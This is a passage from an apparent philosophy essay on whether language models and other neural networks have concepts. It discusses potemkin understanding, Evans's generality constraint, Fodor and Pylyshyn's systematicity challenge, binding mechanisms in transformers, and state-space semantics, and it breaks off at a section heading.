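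Grindrod's argument that today's autoencoders have not found a basic vocabulary of meanings is persuasive, though a better method might find one. His case for returning to holism is weaker, because showing that features are not parts of meanings does not show that they get their meaning from their relations to one another. Features for salt and pepper may lie close together because of what each responds to, so their closeness need not be what gives them meaning. Fodor could accept every fact about which features lie close together and still say that each has its meaning independently. Grindrod himself admits that the way autoencoders produce features, as a flat list with separate labels, suggests atomism.

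His condition that features be countable is also stricter than he needs. Points on a continuous curve, such as the one Bhalla and colleagues found representing years, also have distances between them, so a holist could keep the idea of neighbours and give up the network of separate items.

More importantly for conceptual role, the nearness of two concepts doesn't show which inferences a model draws between them. The distance between "arthritis" and "inflammation" is the same in both directions, but having arthritis implies having inflamed tissue and not the reverse. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" may also be close neighbours because they often occur in the same contexts, although one excludes the other. Two models could therefore have the same map of neighbours and draw quite different conclusions.

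### Functional concept proxies

Florian Boge (2024) uses the idea of a functional concept proxy to describe networks that seem to reason with a concept but fail in ways that people do not. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* defines such a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, as a state that has the same causes and effects as a concept in all those tasks, but not in some task outside the set.

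The definition is deliberately undemanding. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for PERSON, and says deep networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody built in. Some of these proxies might be for features of the data that no human has a concept of, so a network could succeed at a scientific task without scientists understanding why.

Boge gives two reasons for not calling these states concepts. The first is that people sometimes draw conclusions from conscious imagery, for example by varying the sides of an imagined triangle, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious. The second, which he relies on more, is that concepts are "plastic". A student who starts a course on epigenetics knowing almost nothing about the subject can keep connecting the concept of epigenetics to others as she learns. Boge argues that networks lack this plasticity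 because training minimises a single loss.

That argument is weak, because a simple training objective does not limit a network to simple abilities. A chatbot that reads about a new arthritis treatment can often reason about its consequences straight away, although it usually forgets the treatment when the conversation ends. Boge recommended only caution, and expected that later systems might make it easier to attribute concepts to networks.

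The definition also leaves a problem about people. Compared with a rheumatologist's ARTHRITIS, a patient's does the same work in some tasks and fails in others. A failure outside the usual tasks therefore cannot by itself show that a state is only a proxy. What matters is the kind of failure. Boge suggests altering a task slightly to see whether the network lacks a link that the concept should have, such as the one from DOG to LEG, or has links to things without meaning. An example of the latter is an image classifier that changes its answer because of a pattern of dots that people can't even see. His idea can be extended to the clinic's model:

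| Test | Result that suggests a concept | Result that suggests a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about arthritis in unfamiliar ways, without using the word | The model draws most of the usual conclusions | The conclusions disappear when the wording changes |
| Give the model a new fact about arthritis | It adjusts related claims that nobody mentioned | It repeats the fact but adjusts nothing else |
| Erase the arthritis direction | Definitions, diagnoses and advice all get worse | Only one kind of task gets worse |
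| Compare its mistakes across tasks | The same mistake recurs | The mistakes contradict one another |

No single row is decisive, and an erasure can mislead if another state carries the same information.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments on mistakes that contradict one another. It begins by explaining that a short test can show that a student understands haiku because people misunderstand things in few and predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

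"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid, and one such function is correct. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that no person could answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but has a wrong interpretation. If a model has potemkin understanding, exams designed for people are not valid tests of it.

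The researchers used definitions as keystones. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task. The model had to classify examples (is this pair of words a slant rhyme?), generate examples under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks the model got wrong:

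| Task | Overall rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify (errors doubled) | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The researchers doubled the classification figures so that 1 would mean guessing. The models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples.

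In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled the gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. To see how common such conflicts were, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then to classify it in a separate query. The two answers conflicted about a third of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% of the time for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

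Some of the errors may have little to do with the concept. One game theory task asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A model could know what Pareto optimality is and still make an arithmetic mistake. Models also process words as tokens, which makes syllables hard to count. For psychological biases, three experts judged posts from Reddit and their majority opinion was taken as the correct answer, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Discounting such errors could lower the error rates, but these explanations don't account for a model rejecting its own example of a slant rhyme.

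### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. A model first produced something that was supposed to fit a description and then judged whether it did. The scores are corrected for chance:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

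so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When models judged single examples they had produced, the average was 0.89. When they listed several examples, it was 0.60. In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is not reliably different from chance, though a bad rewrite would also lower the score.

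Consistency was a poor sign that a model had grasped a concept well. The more consistent models made more of the medical mistakes in a set that physicians had checked, even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. Much of this link depended on a test of whether a model would give an incomplete explanation and then endorse it. A model that approves of everything it has written will look consistent. The relation held between models but not between concepts within a model, so a model's consistency about arthritis would not predict how well it handles arthritis.

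*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus were better at judging possible answers than at listing all the acceptable ones. In the simplest setting, they scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging but 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, at listing. Both gaps were wider on computer code. Letting models reason closed the gap where they could follow an explicit rule, but reasoning does not always help. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions with an essential part removed. In 78 cases, both reasoning models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, accepted a damaged definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. Sometimes they had supplied the missing part themselves.

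A gap between knowledge and action can also have a harmless explanation. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, models mentioned the right next step but did not choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. The most cautious models did this most. They understood the options but did not commit to one, often because they asked for more information instead.

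Recent models still apply concepts inconsistently, though they do better on simple examples and when they can work through a rule. None of these studies repeats the 2025 test, so they do not show how far the rates it measured have fallen.

### People who define better than they apply

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects to the potemkin results on the grounds that people also define things they cannot apply, as when students memorise definitions to pass exams. It also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave their tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues say only that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors the models made. The post has no data on people either, and its author suspects that people would still do better than the models did.

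In the 1980s and 1990s, David Hestenes and other researchers found that many physics students who could recite Newton's laws still misapplied them. When asked about a collision between a lorry and a small car, they said that the lorry pushes harder on the car than the car does on the lorry, which contradicts the third law. So, at least in physics, a person's correct definition of a concept doesn't show that they can apply it, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it is making a kind of mistake that people also make.

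But the students' mistakes support the other half of the argument because they are consistent. In problem after problem, the students say that heavier or faster things push harder, so a teacher can work out what they believe and correct it. Their concept FORCE has a stable but incorrect role in their reasoning. When a model labels a pair of words a slant rhyme in one query and not in the next, there is no such pattern from which to work out what it believes.

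These failures do not show that the model lacks the concept. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that failing where humans succeed proves an ability is missing only if abilities are all or nothing. Fodor would not count the failures as evidence against possession if the model had the right link to the property. On Peacocke's or Brandom's view they do count against it, but how much depends on whether the model failed at an inference that the concept requires or at one that is just hard.

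Suppose the clinic's model defines arthritis as a disease of the joints, then drafts a reply agreeing with a patient that her arthritis has spread to her thigh muscle. The researchers could check whether the model makes the same mistake when it classifies cases and answers questions about muscles. If it does, it has a false belief about arthritis, much like Burge's patient. If its answer changes from one task to the next, the researchers cannot yet say what it believes, even if its next reply defines arthritis correctly.

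## Recombining concepts in new thoughts

A thinker might reason well with a concept and still be able to use it in only a few thoughts. Imagine someone who can think that Ann has arthritis, and can think about Bob, but cannot think that Bob has arthritis. Most philosophers would deny that this person has the concept ARTHRITIS. In 1982 Gareth Evans turned the point into a requirement, the generality constraint. If a thinker can think that *a* is *F*, then the thinker can also think

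- that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which the thinker has a concept, and
- that *b* is *F*, for every thing *b* that the thinker can think about.

Evans held that a thought about Ann's arthritis draws on two separate abilities, one for thinking about Ann and one for thinking about having arthritis, and that someone with both abilities can use each of them in other thoughts. So anyone who can think that Ann has arthritis and that Bob has asthma can also think that Ann has asthma and that Bob has arthritis, even if they don't believe these things and never have a reason to consider them.

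Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is a prime number", from his constraint. Critics reply that people can reason with these combinations (if Caesar is a prime number, then some prime number crossed the Rubicon), and that we do so to understand metaphors like "Life's but a walking shadow". Other philosophers think the constraint is too strong. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for it and defends a weaker version.

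### A grid of a hundred thoughts

Ten subjects and ten predicates combine into 100 thoughts. Suppose researchers train a small network from scratch on statements about ten patients and ten conditions. Given "Ann has arthritis", it must output Ann's address, which depends on the patient, and the right specialist, which depends on the condition. The researchers train it on 60 of the 100 statements, chosen so that every patient and every condition occurs six times, and test it on the other 40. If it guessed, it would get both the address and the specialist right about one time in a hundred.

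A network that had memorised each of the 60 statements whole would have no basis for getting the other 40 right. If it gets nearly all of them right, what it has learned about arthritis must carry over to patients it has never seen paired with arthritis. The choice of the 60 matters, because if all of Ann's statements were among the 40, the network would fail on them simply for lack of any training on Ann. And if the training set had only ten statements, with no patient or condition repeated, the network could not tell whether an address went with the name or with the disease.

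However, the network could pass this test without combining anything. It might look up an address for "Ann" and a specialist for "arthritis" without representing that Ann has arthritis. To rule this out, the researchers could give it two statements at once, "Ann has arthritis and Bob has asthma", and ask who needs the rheumatologist. A network that represented only which names and conditions came up could answer correctly only by chance.

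It is hard to find 40 combinations that are really new to a pretrained language model because, as Millière and Buckner point out, nobody controls what is in its enormous training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing names and diseases, or by training small networks on artificial data. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, for example, a network trained on many related tasks did well on combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the examples it had to learn from.

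### Thinking of what is not there

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way of meeting the constraint. An animal that can represent a green fruit and a blue bug may also be able to represent a blue fruit, but only when it sees one. It meets the constraint in the weaker way, because it would form any of the combinations given the right stimulus. It may still be unable to use the new representation, even when what it already knows implies, in a few steps, that it should pick the fruit. The stronger way requires being able to form new combinations more or less independently of what one is perceiving, as people do when they plan or wonder.

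The grid tests only the weaker way of recombining concepts, since the researchers supply every new combination in words. A language model always responds to some text, but the text need not contain the combination. If Ann writes that her knuckles are swollen and stiff until noon, and the clinic's model generates the question "Do any of your relatives have arthritis?", the model has apparently combined ANN and ARTHRITIS although her message did not. The researchers could check whether the arthritis direction becomes active before the word appears in the conversation, and whether the model still generates the question when that direction is erased.

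Camp also argues that conceptual thought requires systematic abilities, meaning the ability to think every combination, but does not require a compositional medium. In a compositional medium, such as written language, the parts have fixed contents, and the content of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. A thinker could have all 100 thoughts without such a medium. For example, an engineer could build a device with 100 lamps, one for each thought, and wire each lamp separately to the right causes and effects. The device could represent every combination even though no part of any lamp would stand for Ann.

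The lamps do not explain why a device that can represent that Ann has arthritis can also represent that Bob has it, since the engineer could have left out the lamp for Bob's arthritis. With a compositional medium, the full range of thoughts comes from the parts, without anyone adding each thought separately. Systematic abilities are therefore evidence of a compositional medium, but not proof of one. The evidence is better when a network handles 40 combinations it was never trained on, because nothing in its training rewarded it for forming a separate representation of each one.

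### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this gap in explanation to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. People who understand "Jerry loves Paul" also understand "Paul loves Jerry", and they can understand an unlimited number of new sentences. The classical theory explains both facts by holding that the mind works on symbols that have parts, much as sentences have words. A network learns associations and could learn to handle one of the Jerry and Paul sentences without the other.

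Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that carried out classical symbol processing. But they thought the classical theory would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. On this view, networks either fail to account for systematic thought or account for it by implementing the theory they were supposed to replace.

The best-known reply came from Paul Smolensky, who showed how a list of numbers can have structure without having separate parts. Suppose that (2, 1) stands for Jerry and (1, 3) for Paul. Their sum is (3, 4) whoever loves whom, so adding them loses the difference. But one can instead use four numbers, where the first pair is the lover plus the beloved and the second pair is the lover minus the beloved:

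Jerry loves Paul = (3, 4, 1, −2)

Paul loves Jerry = (3, 4, −1, 2)

No number in either list represents Jerry alone, but a later layer can identify the lover by adding the two pairs and halving the result. In the first list, this gives (4, 2) ÷ 2 = (2, 1), which represents Jerry. The same calculation works for any two people.

Fodor objected that Jerry's own vector never occurs in such a list, so it cannot cause anything. This seems too strict, since a layer that computes who the lover is responds to exactly the difference that Jerry makes to the list. His better objection was that Smolensky had shown only that a network could be systematic, not why it would be. A network that learned a scheme like this from data, without anyone building it in, would partly answer that objection.

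The dilemma is also less troubling for someone who wants to know whether a network has concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking which theory explains the human mind, so "mere implementation" counted as a defeat for connectionism. But a network that implemented a classical symbol system would have parts that recombine freely, so it would meet the generality constraint.

### Four tests drawn from Fodor's theory

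In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick turned Fodor's theory of concepts into tests for neural networks. Fodor had listed five conditions in 1998: concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, are constituents of thoughts and of one another, many are learned, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick assumed that networks learn, and derived four tests from the other conditions.

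The researchers used artificial pictures of simple shapes. The pictures varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy), which gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with a nonsense name. A "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. Each class had 1,000 training pictures. Three of the five networks had already been trained on large collections of photographs, and two started from scratch. A linear classifier predicted the class name from a network's final activations, and linear probes predicted the layout, shape and outline. To remove a property such as layout, the researchers found a direction that separated the layouts, then flattened the activations along that direction.

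| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the names depend on the right visible properties? | Change one property of a picture and keep everything else the same | About 98% of names correct |
| Does a property look the same inside the network in every combination? | Train a probe on some classes and test it on others | About 75% correct after training on classes that differed in only one property, and better after training on 15 of the 18 classes |
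| Can one property be taken out without damaging the others? | Remove a property, then run all the probes | The probes lost that property and mostly kept the others |
| Do the properties help to cause the name? | Remove a property, then ask for the name | All five networks still got the removed property right far more often than chance |

Lovering and Pavlick count the first three results as passes, with some reservations. When 99% of the training pictures in each class shared a colour, even the pretrained networks named only about 75% of recoloured pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% for guessing. People also had trouble sorting new pictures after seeing three examples of each class. The majority answer among 150 people was right only 63% of the time, mainly because fuzzy outlines are hard to see.

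The probe results on new classes are a small version of the grid for a network's internal states. They suggest that HORIZONTAL is much the same state whether the shapes are ovals or rectangles. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that reasoning depends on this kind of sameness. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "rabbits" counts as the same symbol in both.

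The failure on causation is harder to interpret. The probes could no longer find the layout, but the classifier could still use it to tell a "dax" from a "slup". The classifier may have relied on a separate state that the network had for the whole combination, like one of the engineer's lamps. Or several directions may have carried the layout, and the researchers removed only the most obvious one. When they removed more directions, the networks got worse at everything, including properties the removal should not have affected. Lovering and Pavlick accept that they cannot tell whether the networks or the removal method was at fault.

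They then looked for a causal link across the layers of the networks. Perhaps early layers represent the separate properties, and later layers build the combination from them. If the probes at some layer were right 90% of the time about layout, 80% about shape and 90% about outline, and their mistakes were independent, names built from their answers would be right about 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). For most of the networks, the accuracy of a name classifier at each layer was close to the accuracy predicted this way. But before the last layer, the classifier and the probes mostly made mistakes on different pictures. This does not rule out a link, because two classifiers that both have to guess will often guess differently.

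The tests also leave out much of what Fodor meant by constituents. A "dax" is horizontal, oval and clean, and the order of those features doesn't matter, whereas the meaning of "Jerry loves Paul" depends on who is in which position.

### Practice at combining

Researchers use miniature languages to test combinations in which order matters. Millière and Buckner distinguish lexical generalisation (putting known words into familiar grammatical structures) from structural generalisation (building structures that were not in the training data). On artificial benchmarks, standard transformers are nearly perfect at lexical generalisation but fail almost completely at structural generalisation, for example when phrases such as "the cup on the table in the hall" nest more deeply than in training. Later researchers traced some of these failures to quirks in the benchmarks' answer format, and transformers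 improved significantly once those quirks were removed.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) say they have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training a network specifically to combine things. Each training episode uses a new language whose words stand for colours or operations on colours. If "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "dax fep" means red red red, the network should work out that "wif fep" means green green green. The words mean something else in the next episode, so memorising them doesn't help. According to Millière and Buckner, the trained network was as accurate as people on new instructions and made similar kinds of mistakes.

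In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer in the same way, and it answered 95.2% of the new questions correctly. But most of the questions were new only in their vocabulary. Of the 200 test languages, 178 used a combination of rule types that had appeared in training, and only one contained a rule type absent from training. Accuracy also fell from 98.4% on two-word questions to 64.5% on eight-word questions, although training had included both lengths.

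Some of their tests changed the kind of rule. In training, the network had seen only words that stood for a single colour. When the examples implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow, the network could reproduce every example, but when asked what "dax" meant by itself, it gave one colour. It did much better, scoring 95%, when a rule was new only in how it paired familiar components. Lake and Baroni had said from the start that the method should work only on tasks like those in training, so they could accept most of these failures.

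They would find another of the results harder to accept. Willkomm and colleagues gave the network examples of two rules, one that reverses the order of its parts (*f*) and one that keeps it (*g*), including examples that used both. The network then had to answer questions with three operations:

- It got every question of the form *fff* right.
- It got no question of the form *fgf* right, and usually answered as if the question had been *fff*.
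- When the researchers asked for the inner part of an *fgf* question and the outer step separately, it got both right 98.8% of the time.

The network had seen both rules, and questions of this length, in training. It can use *f*, use *g* and handle three operations in a row, but it can't combine them in this arrangement, which Evans's constraint rules out.

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that training of this kind does not guarantee systematic behaviour, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is still open. They are right that Lake and Baroni's network does not meet it. It is less clear whether a guarantee is a reasonable demand, because people also make unsystematic mistakes, and nobody has tested people on the *fgf* questions. Willkomm and colleagues also suggest that large language models may have the same weakness, hidden by the variety of their training text. That may be so, but a model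 that writes out its reasoning could answer the inner part first and then apply the outer step, and even Lake and Baroni's small network could do each of those steps separately.

Research on language models themselves has given less clear results. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested twelve open models on how adjectives combine with nouns. A red car is a red vehicle, for instance, but a small elephant is not a small animal. An alleged thief may not be a thief, and a turncoat is not a coat. The models' scores varied widely, and often fell in larger models or after training to follow instructions. Yet probes predicted the right answers from the models' activations at better than chance throughout. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about these combinations but do not reliably use it.

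Another possible explanation is that some of the models strongly preferred one answer, in which case their scores reveal little about whether they can combine an adjective with a noun. On the task about cars and elephants, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would score on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions if it gave the same answer every time. Three models from different families also had identical scores of 78.49 on the task about records and thieves. Dhar and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results don't show whether the models use what the probes found. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now available.

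### Keeping track of who has what

Some researchers have looked inside transformers for the machinery of combination. Millière and Buckner describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models mark things that belong together with a shared tag, called a binding ID. For "Ann has arthritis and Bob has asthma", a simplified version of the activations would be

at "Ann": ANN + *b*₁  at "arthritis": ARTHRITIS + *b*₁

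at "Bob": BOB + *b*₂  at "asthma": ASTHMA + *b*₂

The tags *b*₁ and *b*₂ are vectors in a part of the activation space that the model uses for such tags. The model answers "What does Ann have?" by finding the condition whose tag matches Ann's. If this account is right, swapping the tags on the two names should make the model answer that Ann has asthma, even though its representations of Ann and of asthma have not changed.

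This is roughly what the generality constraint requires. The tag isn't specific to Ann or arthritis, so the model can use it to join any name to any condition. A model that works this way can also tell "Ann has arthritis and Bob has asthma" from "Ann has asthma and Bob has arthritis", which it couldn't do if it only stored a list of the four items. Unlike Smolensky's scheme, this one developed in training without anyone designing it.

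Transformers can also learn to track variables. Given the lines "*a* = 7", "*b* = *a*" and "*c* = *b*", a system has to follow the chain back to find that *c* is 7. According to Millière and Buckner, transformers trained on artificial data developed specialised circuits that handle such tasks by using the activation space as an addressable memory, so that a later step can look up what an earlier one stored. Researchers worked out the whole procedure another transformer used for an artificial task, and found that some components passed along the positions of words while others fetched what a function should apply to.

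These findings count against the idea that transformers only store many separate combinations. But they come from particular, mostly artificial tasks, so they do not show that a model uses the same mechanisms whenever it reads about patients. The clinic's researchers could test this by giving their model a message about two patients, swapping the tags, and checking whether the advice about arthritis now goes to the wrong patient. Millière and Buckner leave open whether such mechanisms amount to a classical symbol system.

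### A label that gives access to stored information

Free combination may be only half of what concepts do in human thinking. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Nobody has seen one, but readers can fairly easily picture the scene, with snow and skis, and they would probably expect a moving crab to be going downhill. The concepts combine as words do, and each also brings in images and expectations from elsewhere in the mind.

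On Shea's account, a concept is a label in working memory, where people hold whatever they are currently thinking about. Labels combine freely, so they support quite general reasoning, such as inferring "some plants are purple" from "lavender is a purple plant". A label also gives access to stored information. In earlier work, Shea (2022) gives the example of PARIS, a concept that lets him retrieve the belief that Paris is the capital of France. But much of the information is not stored as beliefs, including what things look like, how to move, how to get from one place to another and how it would feel to be there.

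*Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking* describes someone who works out whether a stuffed chair will fit in the car without putting its size into words. She imagines pushing it onto the back seat, sees that it won't go, and decides to borrow a van. Margolis, the paper's author, also suggests that language may help people come closer to meeting the generality constraint. Someone without words might never think to combine COLOURLESS, GREEN and IDEAS, but the phrase "colourless green ideas" is as easy to form as "priceless golden artifacts". If he is right, language models may have acquired the part of human generality that depends on words and still lack the rest.

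The philosopher Sarah Fisher relies on Shea's account in *Distinctively Human* when she denies that language models have concepts. A language model cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so it cannot simulate doing these things. Fisher adds that models seem to lack a long-term memory for facts about lavender. They produce a likely series of words, which happens to express facts because people's writing does.

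Her point about memory is the weaker of the two. A model's weights store a lot of information, and its internal states can retrieve it. When researchers swapped one model's Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". It seems to have looked up the capital of the state it was processing.

Her point about the senses applies to models that take in only text, but many current chatbots also process pictures, and some process sound. Shea notes that developers can add images or video to a language model, and that one connected to a robot might count as using sensorimotor knowledge. He even wonders whether a model trained on text alone, if it has learned which colours resemble which, might have something like a colour space in which it could run simulations.

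Still, Fisher has in mind more than taking in pictures. People can use their visual system to think about a chair they can't see, such as one still in the shop. A model that describes photographs of chairs correctly may answer a written question about fitting one into a car using only what it learned from text. To test whether it also draws on visual information, researchers could identify the states that the model uses to judge sizes in pictures, disrupt them, and see whether its answers to written questions about size get worse. If they do, the model's CHAIR would give access to visual information even when the model has no picture to look at.

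Shea does not think that a model must pass this test to have concepts, since "concept" can be defined more or less strictly. A strict definition could require everything he finds in human thinking, including working memory, control over attention, monitoring of one's own thoughts, and a shared mental space that brings different kinds of information together. Shea began with examples, the elements of the thoughts people have when they deliberate, rather than a definition. He therefore allows that even free recombination could turn out not to be a feature of concepts, because people might manage with clever links between representations that combine only in limited ways.

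### Whether to keep the notion of a concept

In a review of Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface*, Machery (2026) admires Shea's account but doubts that the idea of a label is clear enough. Thinking about cats can bring to mind what cats look like, but also a poem. Shea needs to explain why CAT is a label for the first kind of information and not for the second. He can't just say that the first is about cats, because it is unclear what would make, say, a stored pattern of movement "about" cats. And if a concept is a label for everything it can bring to mind, it is not a label for anything in particular.

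Researchers who amplify the clinic's arthritis direction could have the same problem, because the model might write about damp weather as well as joints.

Machery also asks what makes two uses of a label uses of the same concept. Shea answers that both connect to the same lasting store of information, even if the labels differ. But formal reasoning, as in the case of the turtles and the Ferraris, seems to need symbols that match in form. Researchers may find one direction for arthritis in an early layer of a network and a very different one in a late layer. On Shea's view, these can belong to the same concept if they give access to the same information. Someone who thinks symbols must match in form would also want to find a mechanism that translates one direction into the other.

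Machery's own view is more radical. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he argued that psychologists should drop the notion of a concept altogether. He takes concepts to be the bodies of information people use when they classify things and draw conclusions, and a person may have several of these for the same category. He thinks prototypes, exemplars and theories have too little in common for a science of concepts to discover much about them as a group, so psychologists would do better to study each kind separately.

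Pluralists agree that there are several kinds of concept but keep the word "concept", because they think the kinds have something important in common. One proposal is that concepts of every kind are used in central thinking, as opposed to perception, and make it reasonable to attribute beliefs to whoever has them. On this view, some kinds need not recombine as freely as Evans required. An animal, or a network like the one that failed on *fgf*, might then have concepts of a less flexible kind.

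Shea can accept all of Machery's evidence about people, because he attributes the variety to the stored information and not to the label. But this works only if there is a label, and researchers can test whether a network has one. They might find a single state for arthritis that the model can combine with its representation of any patient, and whose removal cuts the model off from everything it has stored about the disease. Or they might find one state at work when the model defines arthritis, another when it suggests a diagnosis and a third when it gives advice, with nothing connecting them. Machery's proposal would then fit the network well, even if he is wrong about people.

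## Whether a model's concept is the same as the human one

If the clinic's researchers find a single state for arthritis that works as a label in Shea's sense, they could say with some confidence that the model has a concept. A doctor who reads their results will probably assume that this is her own concept ARTHRITIS, and will expect the model to draw the same conclusions and make the same kinds of mistakes as a doctor. Whether she is right depends on what makes two concepts the same.

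If only reference matters, Burge's patient and his doctor share a concept, even though the patient thinks that arthritis can spread to the thigh. But this standard also treats some concepts as the same when a thinker keeps them apart. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the British and American names for the same painkiller. A traveller who doesn't know this may have two concepts for one drug, and could take a full dose under each name. Philosophers call this Frege's problem, and say that the two concepts differ in cognitive significance, as HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS did for the Babylonians.

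A model with one state for both names has the reference right, but it would be a bad guide to what the traveller believes. Cognitive significance is also hard to compare across thinkers. The usual test is whether one thinker finds it obvious that two of her own concepts refer to the same thing, and that test can't compare a person's concept with a model's. Researchers can at most check whether the model distinguishes the same concepts that the person does.

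Conceptual role is a stricter standard, and philosophers who compare concepts by role still need a way to measure similarity. One way is to compare where a concept sits relative to others. If arthritis is close to tendinitis and far from asthma for both people and a model, perhaps their concepts are alike to the extent that such relations match.

### The dispute over state-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning, state-space semantics, on this idea. In this theory, concepts are points, regions or trajectories in spaces of neural activation (Churchland 2007, *Neurosemantics*). In one of his simplified examples, every face has a position in a three-dimensional space, and faces that people find similar lie close together.

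In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nearness makes sense only within one space. To compare one person's DOG with another's, we first have to know that their spaces have the same dimensions. That means knowing that a dimension in one space means the same as a dimension in the other, but Churchland had hoped to do without sameness of meaning.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare two networks without matching their dimensions. One gives both networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every two activations within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. Because the method compares only distances, the networks can have different numbers of neurons. Rotating or shifting a network's activation space doesn't change its distances, and stretching the space evenly doesn't change the correlation.

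They tried this on small networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four codes. Three codes recorded the light at various wavelengths, and the fourth numbered the samples in order, which carried some information because the samples were grouped by colour. The correlations were all above 0.87 between networks that used the same code but started from different random weights, and above 0.8 between networks that used different light codes. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 neurons in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.93 with others trained on the same code.

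Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different senses and different numbers of neurons may represent the world in similar ways. But their second experiment shows that networks can learn the same five labels and still arrange the colours quite differently inside. The correlation between networks trained on light readings and networks trained on sample numbers was only about 0.3. They thought this was probably because these networks had trained for less time.

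Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that even if the measure shows that two brains arrange their states alike, it takes a further argument to show that the states have similar content. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as heaviness. Fodor and Lepore also doubted that an overlap in semantic dimensions is enough to make two concepts similar. Suppose two people agree about how hard, black and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. It is unclear whether their concepts of a rock are similar, and the geometry does not determine how much weight the disagreement should have.

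Their other argument is that similar meanings can't replace identical ones. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Someone who wants a diamond has no reason to go to a shop that she thinks sells only something similar. Similarity is also always similarity in some respect. Cats are like leopards, and leopards are like explosions in being dangerous, but cats are not like explosions.

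According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism (2014 version), Laakso and Cottrell's work answers the first objection, about networks with different structures, but a theory of meaning based on similarity still faces severe obstacles. The entry also describes a problem from Calvo Garzón's *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003). Two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so their concepts will have little similarity on a measure that includes everything they know, even though both can think about grandmothers perfectly well.

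Both sides can be right if they are measuring different things. Fodor and Lepore point out that Churchland seems to let causal links to the world determine what a dimension such as redness means, and they ask why a causal link should not also determine what DOG means. One could accept this and use a theory of reference to determine what a concept is about, then use Laakso and Cottrell's distances to measure how similar two conceptions of that thing are. The grandmother problem then disappears, because two people's conceptions of their grandmothers really do differ.

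### A worked example, and a perfect match that misleads

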